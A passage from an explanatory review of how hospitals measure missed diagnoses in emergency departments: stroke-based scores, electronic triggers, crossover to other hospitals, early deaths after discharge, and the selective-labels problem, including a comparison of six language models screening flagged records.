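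An auditor would struggle to object, because many of the 50 patients really were nauseated. Johns Hopkins has been developing a version that selects patients by the symptom they came in with. This would be much harder to do under that version, because a department would have to change what it records when patients arrive, before its doctors know which cases are worrying.

Over-testing is probably a greater danger, because it requires no dishonesty. A department that admitted every dizzy patient would have no discharges to count, and one that gave everyone an MRI would send home fewer patients with strokes. At the average score of 17.7, one excess stroke occurs for every 565 patients sent home. Scanning all of them would also find some minor strokes that would never have got worse, but 565 scans are a lot to do for each major stroke that might be prevented.

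Committee members warned of "diametrically opposed incentives" for emergency doctors, who are also under pressure to order fewer scans. Johns Hopkins Medicine says 35 percent of patients with inner-ear causes already get a CT scan, which detects these strokes poorly. It accepts that anyone who publishes the scores should also track CT and MRI use.

The Tele-Dizzy results suggest that a department can reduce both missed strokes and unnecessary scans. Only 1.7 percent of the service's patients had CT scans, compared with 49.2 percent of the comparison group, and MRI use among patients without strokes was about the same in both groups. But Tele-Dizzy had specialists and special goggles, and it did not then run in the evenings or at weekends. A department without such help may find it easier to order more scans.

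### The delay before a score is complete

Because strokes are rare, the measure covers three years of visits, and it needs another 360 days of follow-up for each patient to establish the base rate. A score for 2015 to 2017 is therefore incomplete until the end of 2018, two and a half years after the average visit.

Johns Hopkins updates the score every year, but each update replaces only a third of the visits. Suppose a department with a true score of 18 stops missing strokes altogether on 1 January 2017. Leaving chance aside, its year-end score would be 12 in 2018, 6 in 2019 and 0 in 2020. A manager who looked at the 2018 score might conclude that the new training had largely failed.

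A department could get an earlier indication by counting strokes in the first 30 days after each visit and using the base rate from previous years. It could also shorten the period to one year, but a department with 500 discharges in three years has only about 167 in one, and would expect 0.4 early strokes. It would have none about two-thirds of the time, whether or not its doctors had improved. To learn anything sooner, it would have to read the records of the patients who came back.

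## Electronic triggers that send records to a reviewer

A department that sends home 167 dizzy patients a year can learn almost nothing from its stroke rate. But if two of those patients come back with strokes, a doctor can read both records in a few minutes. An electronic trigger is a rule that finds such patients automatically. A computer searches the hospital's health records for a pattern that tends to follow a missed diagnosis and sends each matching record to a clinician, who decides whether the first doctor made an error.

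SPADE measures patterns across many patients, so it needs no reviewer, but it can't identify individual errors. In the worked example with 50 early strokes, a trigger would flag all 50 for reviewers to examine one at a time. The department would then have specific cases to discuss with its doctors, but the reviews would have the usual problems of record review, such as sparse notes and hindsight bias.

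The two methods also usually count different things. Reviewers in most trigger studies look only for missed opportunities to make the right diagnosis, so they would not count some of the strokes that SPADE counts.

Khan and colleagues point out that some triggers can work before the patient comes to harm. For example, a rule might flag an abnormal bowel cancer screening test that nobody has followed up after two months. Most of the published studies, however, start from something that has already gone wrong.

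### Building a trigger

A team first chooses which events will send a record to a reviewer. Enayati, Sir and colleagues (2021), in *Monitoring Diagnostic Safety Risks in Emergency Departments*, planned to start with three: an unscheduled return that ends in admission within 7 to 10 days, a transfer from an ordinary ward to intensive care within 24 hours, and a death in the emergency department or within 24 hours of admission. They kept others in reserve, including a change of hospital service within 48 hours. For example, a patient admitted under the medical team who moves to the surgeons a day later may have been misdiagnosed on arrival.

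A programmer then writes the rule as a database query. To find patients who returned and were admitted, the query takes each visit after which the patient went home, finds that patient's next visit, and checks that it was unscheduled, fell within the time limit and led to admission. The query also excludes events that don't suggest a missed diagnosis, such as planned surgery or the death of a patient receiving palliative care.

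The first version of a trigger usually flags many irrelevant records. Clinicians read a sample, note why each false alarm arose, and ask the programmer to change the query. In *Epidemiology of diagnostic errors in pediatric emergency departments using electronic triggers*, a study of five children's emergency systems, Mahajan, White and colleagues (2025) tested their rules on one month of records from 2018 before running them on all of 2019.

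Reviewers also need a consistent way to judge the records. Many use the Revised Safer Dx Instrument, a form with 13 items that they rate from 1 to 7. The first twelve items guide reviewers through aspects of the case such as the patient's history, the examination and the list of possible diagnoses, but only the last item counts towards the verdict.

The form makes reviews more consistent, but its accuracy is hard to establish. In *Accuracy of the Safer Dx Instrument to Identify Diagnostic Errors*, Al-Mutairi, Meyer and colleagues tested an earlier version on 389 primary-care records, 129 of them with errors. They treated as correct the verdicts of doctors who had read the same records for a previous study. This kind of test can show that reviewers agree with other reviewers, but neither group can consider facts missing from the record.

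### Return visits in primary care

*Electronic Health Record-Based Surveillance of Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care* (Singh, Giardina and colleagues, 2011) is one of the few studies to include unflagged visits. It applied two rules to 212,165 visits over a year at a Veterans Affairs (VA) facility, part of the US health system for former soldiers, and at a large private health system. The first rule flagged a visit if the patient had an unplanned hospital admission between 24 hours and 14 days later. The second flagged a remaining visit if the patient came back within 14 days for an unscheduled, urgent or emergency visit. Visits that neither rule flagged served as controls.

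Two doctors from outside institutions read each record independently, and a third settled disagreements. They counted an error only if, at the first visit, the clinician had or could easily have obtained enough information to make or pursue the correct diagnosis.

| Group | Records | Errors | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted within 14 days | 674 | 141 | 20.9% |
| Other unscheduled return within 14 days | 669 | 36 | 5.4% |
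| Controls | 614 | 13 | 2.1% |

For the first two groups, the last column shows the positive predictive value. Errors were about ten times as common in records with an admission within two weeks as in the controls, and the values were almost the same in both health systems.

Singh and colleagues had tested an earlier version of these rules in a clinic staffed by trainees. They set the limit for return visits at 14 days because they found in pilot reviews that returns after three or four weeks had less to do with the first visit. They also tried to exclude planned admissions. For the admission rule, the share of flagged records that were useless from the start, for instance because the patient had only seen a dietician, fell from 34.1 to 15.6 percent, and the positive predictive value rose from 16.1 to 20.9 percent. For the return rule, the positive predictive value fell from 9.7 to 5.4 percent,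 even though fewer records were useless. The clinicians also differed between the two tests, so it's hard to know how much the refinement helped.

The reviewers' agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.37. They disagreed on 285 records, and the third reviewer found an error in 29.8 percent of these, or about 85. Nearly half of the errors in the study therefore depended on the third reviewer's decision.

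Hindsight bias may also explain part of the tenfold difference. Nobody told the reviewers which records the rules had flagged, but they read the notes from the following months and would have seen any hospital admission recorded in them. To limit the bias, Singh and colleagues did not ask reviewers to judge harm.

### Errors among unflagged visits

A trigger can have a good positive predictive value and still miss most errors. Suppose a rule flags 1,000 of a hospital's 100,000 visits, and reviewers find errors in 200 of them. Reviewers also read a random sample of the other 99,000 visits and find errors in 2 percent of the sample.

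| | Error | No error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| All visits | 2,180 | 97,820 | 100,000 |

The positive predictive value is 200 out of 1,000, or 20 percent. The sensitivity is 200 out of 2,180, or about 9 percent. The trigger is a good use of reviewers' time, because 1,000 records chosen at random would contain only about 22 errors. But a hospital that treated the 200 as its total number of errors would underestimate that total by a factor of about eleven.

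The sensitivity depends almost entirely on the 2 percent error rate among unflagged visits, which is hard to measure precisely. If that rate came from 10 errors in a sample of 500 records, its 95 percent interval would run from about 1 to 3.6 percent. The unflagged visits could then contain from 950 to 3,600 errors, and the sensitivity could be between 5 and 17 percent.

Reviewers' mistakes also matter more among the unflagged visits than among the flagged ones. If reviewers wrongly find an error in 1 of every 100 sound records, about half of the 1,980 errors aren't real, and the sensitivity is about 17 percent. The same mistake rate would account for only 8 of the 200 errors among the flagged visits. Errors that left no trace in the notes would make the estimated sensitivity too high.

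The private health system in the primary-care study had 106,022 visits, and the admission rule flagged 220 patients. With a positive predictive value of 20.9 percent, about 46 of those patients had an error. If 2.1 percent of the remaining visits also contained an error, there were about 2,200 more, so the rule found roughly 2 percent of all errors. The estimate is crude, partly because the same wrong diagnosis may persist over several visits. But even if the control rate were only 1 percent, near the bottom of its plausible range, the rule would have found only about 4 percent.

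Many of those other errors may have been minor, and Singh and colleagues mention patients who recovered without further care. Sensitivity could therefore be low for all errors combined but higher for the errors that matter most. The study can't show whether it was, because the severity of the errors was not assessed.

The unflagged sample has to be random for this calculation. Enayati and colleagues planned to pair each flagged visit with an unflagged one, matched by the patient's age group and sex, the reason for the visit, the clinician and the arrival time. Reviewers who read samples of both can tell whether flagged visits contain more errors than similar unflagged visits. They can't calculate the sensitivity from these samples, because the matched visits resemble the flagged ones instead of the other 99,000.

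### Returns within 72 hours

Return visits to the emergency department are a poor trigger, although most hospitals already track them, often within a 72-hour window. Mahajan and colleagues cite a study by Aaronson and colleagues in which fewer than 3 percent of such returns involved a diagnostic error. At five minutes a record, a reviewer would spend nearly three hours finding each error.

Patients may return even when the first diagnosis was right. A child's cold can turn into bronchiolitis, an infection of the small airways. Some patients return because a wound needs checking, their tablets cause side effects, or they can't get an appointment with their own doctor. Others return because the emergency doctor told them to come back if they felt worse. A department that gives this advice carefully may provide better care and have more returns than one that doesn't.

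The three-day limit also excludes many of the most serious errors. In the Southern California study, more than a third of the strokes after dizziness visits happened after the first week.

Counting only return visits that end in admission removes many of the trivial ones. Marks, Gibney and colleagues (2026), in *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED Using eTriggers*, had two emergency physicians read each of 191 records from nine US hospitals in which a patient went home and was admitted within 72 hours. The physicians found errors in 21, a positive predictive value of 11.0 percent. They also found errors in 18 of 97 patients (18.6 percent) who moved from an ordinary ward to intensive care within 24 hours.

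Error rates were much lower in children. The five systems studied by Mahajan and colleagues together had about 388,000 emergency visits a year, and 7,615 records met the rule for an unscheduled return with admission within 10 days. Reviewers examined 1,996 of these and found errors in 3.0 percent, compared with 1.9 percent of 829 transfers to intensive care and none of 112 deaths. Some of the children who died had no heartbeat when they arrived, so there was no diagnosis for the emergency doctors to miss.

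Children may have fewer missed diagnoses than adults, especially at large children's hospitals, but the method of review also differed. In the children's study, one doctor first looked over each record quickly and discarded it if an error seemed very unlikely. This removed 2,786 of the 2,937 records. Of the 151 that received a full review, 76, or about half, had an error. The triggers' overall positive predictive value was 2.6 percent rather than 50 percent because it counts all 2,937 records, including those the doctor discarded.

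The quick look saved much time, but Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that it may have discarded some records with real errors. The reviewers worked at the hospitals they were judging, and some may have been more reluctant than others to find fault. The share of flagged records with an error ranged from 0.6 to 4.4 percent between hospitals. A positive predictive value therefore depends on the reviewers as well as the rule, and a difference between two studies may come from either.

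Although their yields were modest, the triggers found errors that the hospitals would probably not have noticed otherwise. The hospitals' ordinary quality checks had caught only 1 of the 76. More than half of the 76 errors had harmed the child. Doctors most often missed brain lesions, infections and bleeding (14 cases), followed by pneumonia or lung abscess (12) and appendicitis (8).

### What narrower rules gain and lose

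A team can raise the yield further by specifying both the symptom and the disease, as SPADE does. In *Validation of an electronic trigger to measure missed diagnosis of stroke*, Vaghani, Wei and colleagues (2021) searched the VA's national records for patients admitted with a stroke within 30 days of being sent home from an emergency department with a diagnosis of benign headache or dizziness. The rule flagged 398 of the 46,931 stroke-related admissions in 2016 and 2017, and reviewers read all 398.

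Reviewers found a missed opportunity in 124 cases (31.2 percent) and none in 93 (23.4 percent). Another 162 records (40.7 percent) had the wrong codes, and 19 were inconclusive. The reviewers agreed unusually well (kappa 0.81), perhaps because it is easier to judge one disease than any possible disease.

Wrong codes could also distort SPADE's results, because SPADE relies on the same kind of data and no one reads the records to catch mistakes. The problem is worst for a simple look-back count, such as the "probable" missed strokes in nine states, because it has no late period to subtract as a baseline.

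Reviewers also judged the notes from the first visit inadequate in 66.9 percent of cases with a missed opportunity and 28.0 percent of cases without one. This fits the argument that records are least complete where errors occur, although reviewers may also be more likely to find an error when the notes are poor.

Adding risk factors narrows the rule further. *Machine Learning to Enhance Electronic Detection of Diagnostic Errors* (Zimolzak, Wei and colleagues, 2024) used a rule that selected VA patients who had risk factors for stroke, went home after coming in with dizziness, and were in hospital with a stroke or TIA within 30 days. Reviewers found errors in 39 of 82 records, or 48 percent. A second rule selected patients with abdominal pain and an abnormal temperature who were in hospital within 10 days, and reviewers found errors in 30 percent of those records.

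| Study | Event that sets off the trigger | Records | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahajan and colleagues | Child returns and is admitted within 10 days | 1,996 | 3.0% |
| Singh and colleagues | Unscheduled return within 14 days of a primary-care visit | 669 | 5.4% |
| Marks and colleagues | Return and admission within 72 hours | 191 | 11.0% |
| Marks and colleagues | Ward to intensive care within 24 hours | 97 | 18.6% |
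| Singh and colleagues | Admission within 14 days of a primary-care visit | 674 | 20.9% |
| Zimolzak and colleagues | Abdominal pain and abnormal temperature, then admission within 10 days | 104 | 30% |
| Vaghani and colleagues | Benign headache or dizziness, then stroke within 30 days | 398 | 31.2% |
| Zimolzak and colleagues | Dizziness with risk factors, then stroke or TIA within 30 days | 82 | 48% |

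The rules that name a symptom (at the bottom of the table) have the highest yields, but the studies aren't strictly comparable. Zimolzak and colleagues appear to have counted only records with a clear verdict. If Vaghani and colleagues had left out the miscoded and inconclusive records, their yield would have been 57 percent.

A narrow rule also flags very few patients. HealthDay's *Rules-Based Electronic Triggers Effectively ID Missed Opportunities in Diagnosis* (2024) describes a later study of six triggers at 1,321 VA sites. The trigger for high-risk stroke flagged 203 records from a five-year period, so most sites would have had no cases to review.

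A narrow rule may leave out the patients whose doctors most need to hear about them. In the nine-state study, the share of strokes with a probable missed diagnosis was highest in adults under 45. Many of these adults would have no recorded risk factors, so a rule that requires both dizziness and a recorded risk factor would miss them. It would also miss every patient whose early symptom was something other than dizziness.

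The hospital in the invented example might narrow its rule to flag 200 visits, of which 100 are errors. The positive predictive value would rise from 20 to 50 percent, but the sensitivity would fall from 9 percent to under 5 percent. That could be the right choice for a department with one reviewer who has an afternoon a month for the work, but probably not for a department that wants to know which kinds of error it makes.

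### Comparing the first diagnosis with a later one

Another approach is to flag patients whose diagnosis changed, whether or not they returned to the emergency department. *Identification of diagnostic discrepancies as a quality assurance measure in emergency medicine* (Marcin, Werthmüller and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,204 patients from four Swiss emergency departments. All had come with abdominal pain, fever, fainting or vague symptoms such as general weakness, and had taken part in a trial of diagnostic software. Study nurses used hospital records, general practitioners or telephone calls to find out each patient's diagnosis 14 days later.

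The method uses the International Classification of Diseases, which arranges diagnoses in a tree. A computer counts the steps along the tree between a patient's first diagnosis and the later one, and flags the patient if there are too many. Two types of high blood pressure are a few steps apart. An inner-ear disorder and a stroke are much further apart because they are in different chapters, so the path between them passes through the root of the tree.

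Two emergency physicians sorted the pairs of diagnoses by hand and judged 101 of them, or 8.4 percent, to be genuinely discrepant.

| Flag the patient if the distance is at least | Discrepancies flagged | Other pairs flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 100% | 15% | 38% |
| 5 steps | 90% | 10% | 44% |

With the lower limit, reviewers would read 263 records instead of 1,204 and still find all the same discrepancies. In 88 of the 162 false alarms, the later diagnosis was merely more precise than the earlier one, and in another 60 the patient had developed a new complication that nobody could have foreseen.

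These results look far better than those of the other triggers, but the test was much easier. The physicians judged only whether two diagnoses differed, which is close to what the software measures, and not whether the first doctor had missed anything. A diagnosis can change because the disease has developed, and an unchanged diagnosis can still be wrong. The software's sensitivity for errors is therefore unknown, because the 100 percent is its sensitivity for discrepancies.

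The standard had other weaknesses. The two physicians agreed with a kappa of only 0.4 on 100 test cases, and after that a single physician judged each case. Marcin and colleagues also assumed that the diagnosis was unchanged for the 303 patients with no documented follow-up care. Trained physicians assigned the codes for research, and a hospital's billing codes may be less precise.

A separate analysis of the same trial gives more direct evidence about errors. It flagged patients who had a change of diagnosis, a return visit or unexpected medical care, or who died. Reviewers found a missed opportunity in 54 percent of the flagged patients and 4 percent of the others. But 4 percent of a large group can still be many errors, and the trial had deliberately recruited patients who were hard to diagnose.

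### Machine learning and language models

Reviewing the flagged records takes most of the effort in using a trigger, so researchers have tried to automate some of it. Zimolzak and colleagues trained a random forest to separate errors from false alarms among the records that their two rules had flagged. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees by majority vote, with each tree built from a slightly different sample of the data. Its inputs were about 150 items per patient, including test results, vital signs and orders from both the first visit and the later hospital stay.

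The forest was scored against the clinicians' verdict on each record. For dizziness, it flagged 39 of the 82 records, and 36 of these were errors, so the positive predictive value rose from 48 percent for all 82 records to 92 percent for the flagged ones. It missed 3 of the 39 errors. For abdominal pain, the positive predictive value rose from 30 to 93 percent, and the forest missed 5 of 31 errors.

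These figures are probably too good, because Zimolzak and colleagues had so few records that they combined those used to train the forest with those kept back to test it. A forest with 150 items to choose from can fit the quirks of 60 patients almost perfectly. If it had trained on 60 of the dizziness records and got them all right, all six mistakes would have been among the other 22. It would then have been right for 73 percent of the patients it hadn't trained on, which is better than guessing but much less impressive.

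A program could also read the notes of the first visit without waiting for the patient to return. Epocrates' *Using AI, simulations to detect missed stroke diagnoses in emergency departments* (2026) describes a study that found 11 terms in emergency notes linked to a missed or delayed stroke diagnosis 30 days later. They included "motor", "coordination" and "cranial nerve", which doctors use when they examine the nervous system. Doctors may mostly do this examination when they already suspect a stroke, which could explain why these terms were linked to missed strokes even if missed strokes have the least detailed notes. A model based on the terms performed well at two academic hospitals, but it still needs validation in emergency departments.

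Large language models can read the notes as a reviewer would. Marks and colleagues gave six models the same instructions and the 288 flagged records that their physicians had already judged. They compared each model's answers with the physicians' final verdicts. If the first two physicians disagreed, they reached a verdict by discussion or with the help of another reviewer. The table shows how many of the errors the physicians had identified were flagged by each model, and how many other records it flagged wrongly.

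| Model | Returns: errors flagged (of 21) | Returns: false alarms (of 170) | Intensive care: errors flagged (of 18) | Intensive care: false alarms (of 79) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 | 75 | 10 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 72 | 4 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 35 | 4 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13 | 52 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 12 | 57 | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9 | 29 | 1 | 2 |

Much of the difference between models comes from how readily they flag a record. Each model also gave a probability of error, and for the returns all six ranked the records about equally well. When comparing a record that had an error with one that didn't, the models gave the record with the error a higher probability 65 to 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For the transfers to intensive care, GPT-5 reached 82 percent, and the others were between 57 and 69 percent.

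A hospital can use these probabilities to set its own limit. Marks and colleagues chose the best model for each trigger and the strictest limit that still caught at least 80 percent of the errors. Physicians would then have read 146 records instead of 288, in about 12 hours instead of 24. However, the researchers chose the models and limits using the same records they used to measure the saving, so a hospital should expect a somewhat smaller saving on new records. They also developed the instructions with Claude Sonnet 4, which may have favoured that model.

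Agreement with physicians was a misleading measure of how well a model detected errors. GPT-5 mini agreed with individual reviewers almost as closely as they agreed with one another, but it flagged only 1 of the 18 errors among the transfers. Most records contained no error, so a model that rarely flags anything will usually agree with the reviewers. A program that flagged nothing would have matched the final verdict in 249 of the 288 cases, or 86 percent.

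None of this helps with the errors that the trigger misses. If the invented hospital used a model to screen its flagged visits, and the model kept 80 percent of the errors among them, the hospital would find 160 of its 2,180 errors, or 7 percent. It could instead have a model read all 100,000 visits, which no team of physicians could do. But if the model performed as GPT-5 mini did on the returns, it would flag about 930 errors along with some 16,700 visits without errors, and only about 5 percent of its flags would be right. The model might do better or worse on ordinary visits, and the hospital would need physicians to read a random sample of them to find out.

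## Outcomes that are never recorded

In the invented case of the dizzy woman, the hospital that sent her home would not learn about her stroke from a score or a trigger, because the ambulance took her to a different hospital nine days later. The first hospital's records would contain only her visit for an inner-ear disorder, with no return visit.

Crossover is a patient's return to a different hospital or health system from the one first visited. Liberman and Newman-Toker cite a one-year study of emergency departments in five health systems, in which 25 percent of the patients who made another visit crossed over. In a large study of missed subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, 37 percent of the misdiagnosed patients crossed over.

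Liberman and Newman-Toker infer that misdiagnosed patients may be especially likely to go elsewhere. A patient whose first doctor found nothing serious might well try another hospital, and an ambulance crew may take a patient with a major stroke to a specialist centre. But the two studies covered different places and kinds of patients, so the gap between 25 and 37 percent is weak evidence for this inference.

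### How crossover changes the estimate

In the worked example, 20,000 discharges were followed by 50 early strokes, 40 more than the base rate predicts. If 37 percent of all stroke admissions were at other hospitals, the first hospital would know of about 31 early strokes and would expect about 6, so it would estimate an excess of about 25.

The 95 percent interval around that estimate runs from about 14 to 36, which excludes the true figure of 40. The interval accounts for chance but not for strokes that were never recorded, so adding patients would narrow it around the wrong number.

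Crossover can also reverse a comparison between hospitals. Suppose a rural hospital has a true attributable rate of 20 per 10,000, and all of its returning patients come back to it. A city hospital with many competitors has a true rate of 30, but 60 percent of its returning patients go elsewhere. Its measured rate would be 12, making it look much safer than the rural hospital.

A look-back study at a single hospital has a similar problem, because the hospital's records don't include earlier visits to other hospitals. A stroke centre might admit dozens of patients whose strokes neighbouring hospitals had missed and find no record of an earlier visit for any of them.

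Liberman and Newman-Toker argue that a hospital without crossover data can still track its own trend, since the measured rate should rise and fall with the true one. This works only if the share of patients who cross over stays the same. If a new stroke centre nearby raised that share from 25 to 37 percent, the measured excess in the example would fall from 30 to 25 even though the number of missed diagnoses had not changed.

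Differences between groups of patients may be misleading for the same reason. In a doctoral dissertation on health records, Yan (2025) warns that the share of outcomes a health system can observe may differ between demographic groups. If patients in one group use more hospitals than patients in another, a single hospital will find fewer of its own errors in the first group.

### Other errors that leave no trace

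Most gaps in the data make an estimate too low, but they don't all affect the same one. The table separates harm, here meaning later strokes caused by a missed diagnosis, from the number of missed diagnoses.

| What happens after the index visit | Estimate of harm | Estimate of missed diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| A missed patient has a stroke and goes to another hospital | Too low | Too low |
| A missed patient dies at home | Too low | Too low |
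| A missed patient returns with a stroke and gets another wrong diagnosis | Too low | Too low |
| A missed patient has a stroke after follow-up ends | Too low | Too low |
| A missed patient recovers without treatment | Correct | Too low |
| A missed patient happens to get the right treatment | Correct | Too low |
| Other patients leave the data before the late period ends | Too high | Too high |

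Plain CT detects fewer than a third of strokes in dizzy patients, so a second doctor who relies on it could easily miss the same stroke the first doctor missed. The patient's return then appears in the data as another visit for a harmless complaint.

A family doctor could accidentally treat a missed stroke by prescribing an anti-clotting drug for a heart condition a few days later. The drug might prevent a major stroke, and nobody would learn of the missed diagnosis. Researchers can allow for such cases, and for patients who recover untreated, by multiplying the excess by about five, but that multiplier is uncertain.

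Losing patients from the late period has the opposite effect because it lowers the base rate. If a fifth of the late strokes in the worked example went uncounted because patients had moved away or changed insurer, the expected number of early strokes would fall from 10 to 8, and the excess would rise from 40 to 42. This error is small compared with the effect of crossover.

### Deaths in the week after going home

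A measure based on hospital admissions leaves out patients who die before they reach a hospital. *Early death after discharge from emergency departments* (Obermeyer, Cohn and colleagues, 2017) counted deaths directly in a 20 percent sample of Medicare fee-for-service claims from 2007 to 2012.

The researchers wanted to study deaths that doctors had probably not expected, so they excluded 43 percent of the 28 million emergency visits in the sample. Most of the excluded visits were by patients who were 90 or older or had a life-limiting illness, such as cancer, diagnosed at the visit or in the year before. The researchers also excluded patients who had recently been in a nursing facility or had received hospice or palliative care.

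Of the 10,093,678 remaining visits that ended with the patient going home, 12,375 were followed by the patient's death within seven days. That is 0.12 percent, or about 10,000 deaths a year nationally. The average age at death was 69. Some of these patients presumably returned to a hospital before they died, so a measure based on admissions would not have missed them all.

The death rate among discharged patients was highest at hospitals that admitted few of their emergency patients. At the fifth of hospitals with the lowest admission rates, 0.27 percent died within a week of discharge, compared with 0.08 percent at the fifth with the highest rates.

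Obermeyer and colleagues found evidence against the possibility that these hospitals simply had sicker patients. Sicker patients should have raised the death rate among those admitted too, but that rate was 3.4 times lower at the low-admission hospitals. Among everyone who came to the emergency department, 0.3 percent died within a week at low-admission hospitals and 1.0 percent at high-admission ones. These rates imply that patients sent home accounted for roughly three-quarters of the deaths at low-admission hospitals and only about 4 percent at high-admission ones.

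Obermeyer and colleagues nevertheless warn against treating the deaths as evidence of error. Doctors in poorly resourced areas may be less likely to record a terminal illness, so more dying patients could have remained in the sample there. Some patients may have preferred to go home without formal palliative care. Rural patients may also have had trouble getting to follow-up appointments.

The weekly death rates show a problem with using a late death rate as the base rate. At the hospitals with the highest admission rates, discharged patients were less likely to die soon after the visit than later in the year, evidently because doctors had kept the sickest patients in hospital. Subtracting the late rate would give a negative excess for these hospitals, even if some early deaths followed missed diagnoses.

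The diagnoses recorded before these deaths were often vague. Confusion or another altered mental state was 4.4 times as common as at other emergency visits, breathlessness was 3.1 times as common, and fatigue 3.0 times. Chest pain was slightly less common than at other visits, perhaps because doctors have standard tests for it. A hospital that tracked only well-known pairs of symptom and disease, such as chest pain and heart attack, would miss many of these patients.

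Liberman and Newman-Toker think an admissions measure can track progress without data on deaths. The mistakes that lead to a death are probably the same ones that lead to an admission, so better diagnosis should reduce both. But a hospital could also improve its care by persuading patients to return sooner when they feel worse. Some who would have died at home would then be admitted, which would make the hospital's score worse.

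### Tests that nobody ordered

Some outcomes are missing because of the doctor's decision. If a doctor sends a dizzy patient home without an MRI, nobody finds out what the MRI would have shown. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, where the "label" is the true answer for a case. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, uses the example of bail. A court finds out whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases them.

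Assuming that untested patients are similar to tested ones can give the wrong answer even about which patients are at greater risk. In an invented example, 2,000 people come to an emergency department with possible heart attacks, half with a normal electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) and half with an abnormal one. Doctors test half of the people with an abnormal ECG, but they test those with a normal ECG only if something else is alarming, such as crushing chest pain.

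| ECG | Tested | Blocked artery among the tested | Untested | Blocked artery among the untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 30 | 15 (50%) | 970 | 5 (0.5%) |
| Abnormal | 500 | 150 (30%) | 500 | 50 (10%) |

Among tested patients, a normal ECG appears to be more dangerous than an abnormal one. A computer model trained only on these patients' ECGs and test results would learn this pattern and wrongly rank untested patients with normal ECGs as higher risk than those with abnormal ones.

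Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found this kind of reversal in real data. They trained three ECG models on patients who had undergone cardiac catheterization, a procedure in which a cardiologist checks the heart's arteries for blockages. Among these patients, the models ranked a patient who needed a blockage treated above one who didn't in 74 to 77 percent of pairs. Among untested patients, they ranked a patient who had a serious cardiac event within 30 days above one who didn't in only 38 to 48 percent of pairs, which is worse than guessing.

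The result depended on which form of the disease the model was trained to predict. A model trained to recognise completely blocked arteries, which often show on an ECG, was right for 71 percent of pairs of untested patients. One trained on unstable angina, a form of heart disease in which the ECG can be normal, was right for 31 percent.

### Heart attacks among untested patients

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, used later outcomes to judge doctors' decisions not to test. The paper, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2022, covers 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors ordered a catheterization or a stress test, which checks the heart under exertion, after 2.9 percent of these visits. Of the tested patients, 14.6 percent then received a stent (a tube that holds an artery open) or bypass surgery,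 which the researchers took as a sign that the test had found a blockage.

They trained a model on most of the patients to predict who would test positive, using 16,405 facts available at the start of the visit, and then applied it to the remaining patients. Among those whom doctors had tested, 1 percent of the tenth with the lowest predicted risk had a positive test, compared with 55 percent of the highest tenth. The researchers estimated that 62 percent of tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved, so doctors were testing many people who were unlikely to benefit.

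Doctors also left many high-risk patients untested, testing only 38 percent of the highest-risk fifth. This alone didn't prove that the doctors were wrong, because they had information the model lacked, such as how ill a patient looked. If the model had been right about the untested high-risk patients, testing them would have produced 2,738 positive results, ten times the number doctors found. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered that implausible. When they added ECGs to the model for the patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for every one of the highest-risk untested patients.

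The researchers therefore checked what happened to untested patients over the next 30 days. They counted heart damage confirmed by a blood test, late treatment of a blockage, dangerous heart rhythms and deaths. Clinical guidelines suggest considering a test when the risk of such an event is above 2 percent. Such events occurred in 1.1 percent of all eligible untested patients, so the doctors had been right about most of them. In the two highest-risk groups, which made up 0.9 percent of the untested, the rate was 8.3 percent.

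The rate was 15.6 percent in the highest-risk group, but that group contained only about 100 visits and 15 events. The broader pattern is more reliable, because rates were above 2 percent for about 7 percent of untested patients.

### Objections to the inference

A doctor might have recognised the danger but decided that the patient was too frail for an invasive procedure. Mullainathan and Obermeyer had excluded patients who were 80 or older, had a poor prognosis, or showed signs of heart damage that the doctor probably knew about. The high-risk untested patients who remained were 58.5 years old on average, almost the same age as the tested ones.

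The researchers also looked at patients who had not had an ECG, which doctors give to almost anyone they suspect of a heart problem, including those too frail for surgery. In the highest-risk quarter, 4.3 percent of these patients had an event, compared with 7.5 percent of all untested patients at that level of risk, so doctors did have some useful private knowledge. But 4.3 percent is still more than twice the guideline threshold, and frailty can't easily explain why these patients didn't get an ECG.

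A harder objection is that the later events may have had other causes. SPADE subtracts a late rate, but Mullainathan and Obermeyer did not, and they counted deaths from any cause. Their model also used predictions of adverse events among untested patients as an input. It may therefore have picked out people who were likely to have a heart problem or die soon for any reason, including some with no blockage on the day of the visit.

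The event rate also depends heavily on which patients count as untested. Schubert and colleagues report events after 12.7 percent of untested visits at an urban teaching hospital, more than ten times the rate in the earlier study. They included only visits with an ECG, and some of their patients may have had heart damage that doctors had already recognised.

A natural experiment provides better evidence. Doctors ordered more tests when certain teams of triage nurses, who first assess patients, were on shift, and which team a patient saw depended mostly on when she arrived. For patients in general, arriving during a high-testing shift made no clear difference to later health. For the fifth of patients at highest risk, it reduced deaths over the following year by about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly a third, compared with arriving during the lowest-testing shifts.

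If the high-risk patients' later events were unrelated to untreated blockages, more testing should not have saved lives. But the teams may have differed in other ways. For example, a nurse who notices that a patient is sweating may also get her seen sooner. Predicted risk also differed slightly between shifts, although the researchers adjusted for it. They point out that generally better care should have helped other patients too, and it apparently did not.

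The study supports the conclusion that doctors missed some heart attacks they should have tested for, but it does not establish precisely how many. Mullainathan and Obermeyer estimate that the number of tests doctors should have done but didn't is between 15.6 and 99.5 percent of the number they already do.

The study obtained deaths from a national register, but it recorded other events only if patients returned to the same health system. Because some patients go to other health systems, the true event rate among untested patients was probably higher than the measured rate, which strengthens the study's case.

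### Recovering the missing outcomes

No single source of data fills all these gaps.

| Remedy | What it adds | What it still leaves out |
|---|---|---|
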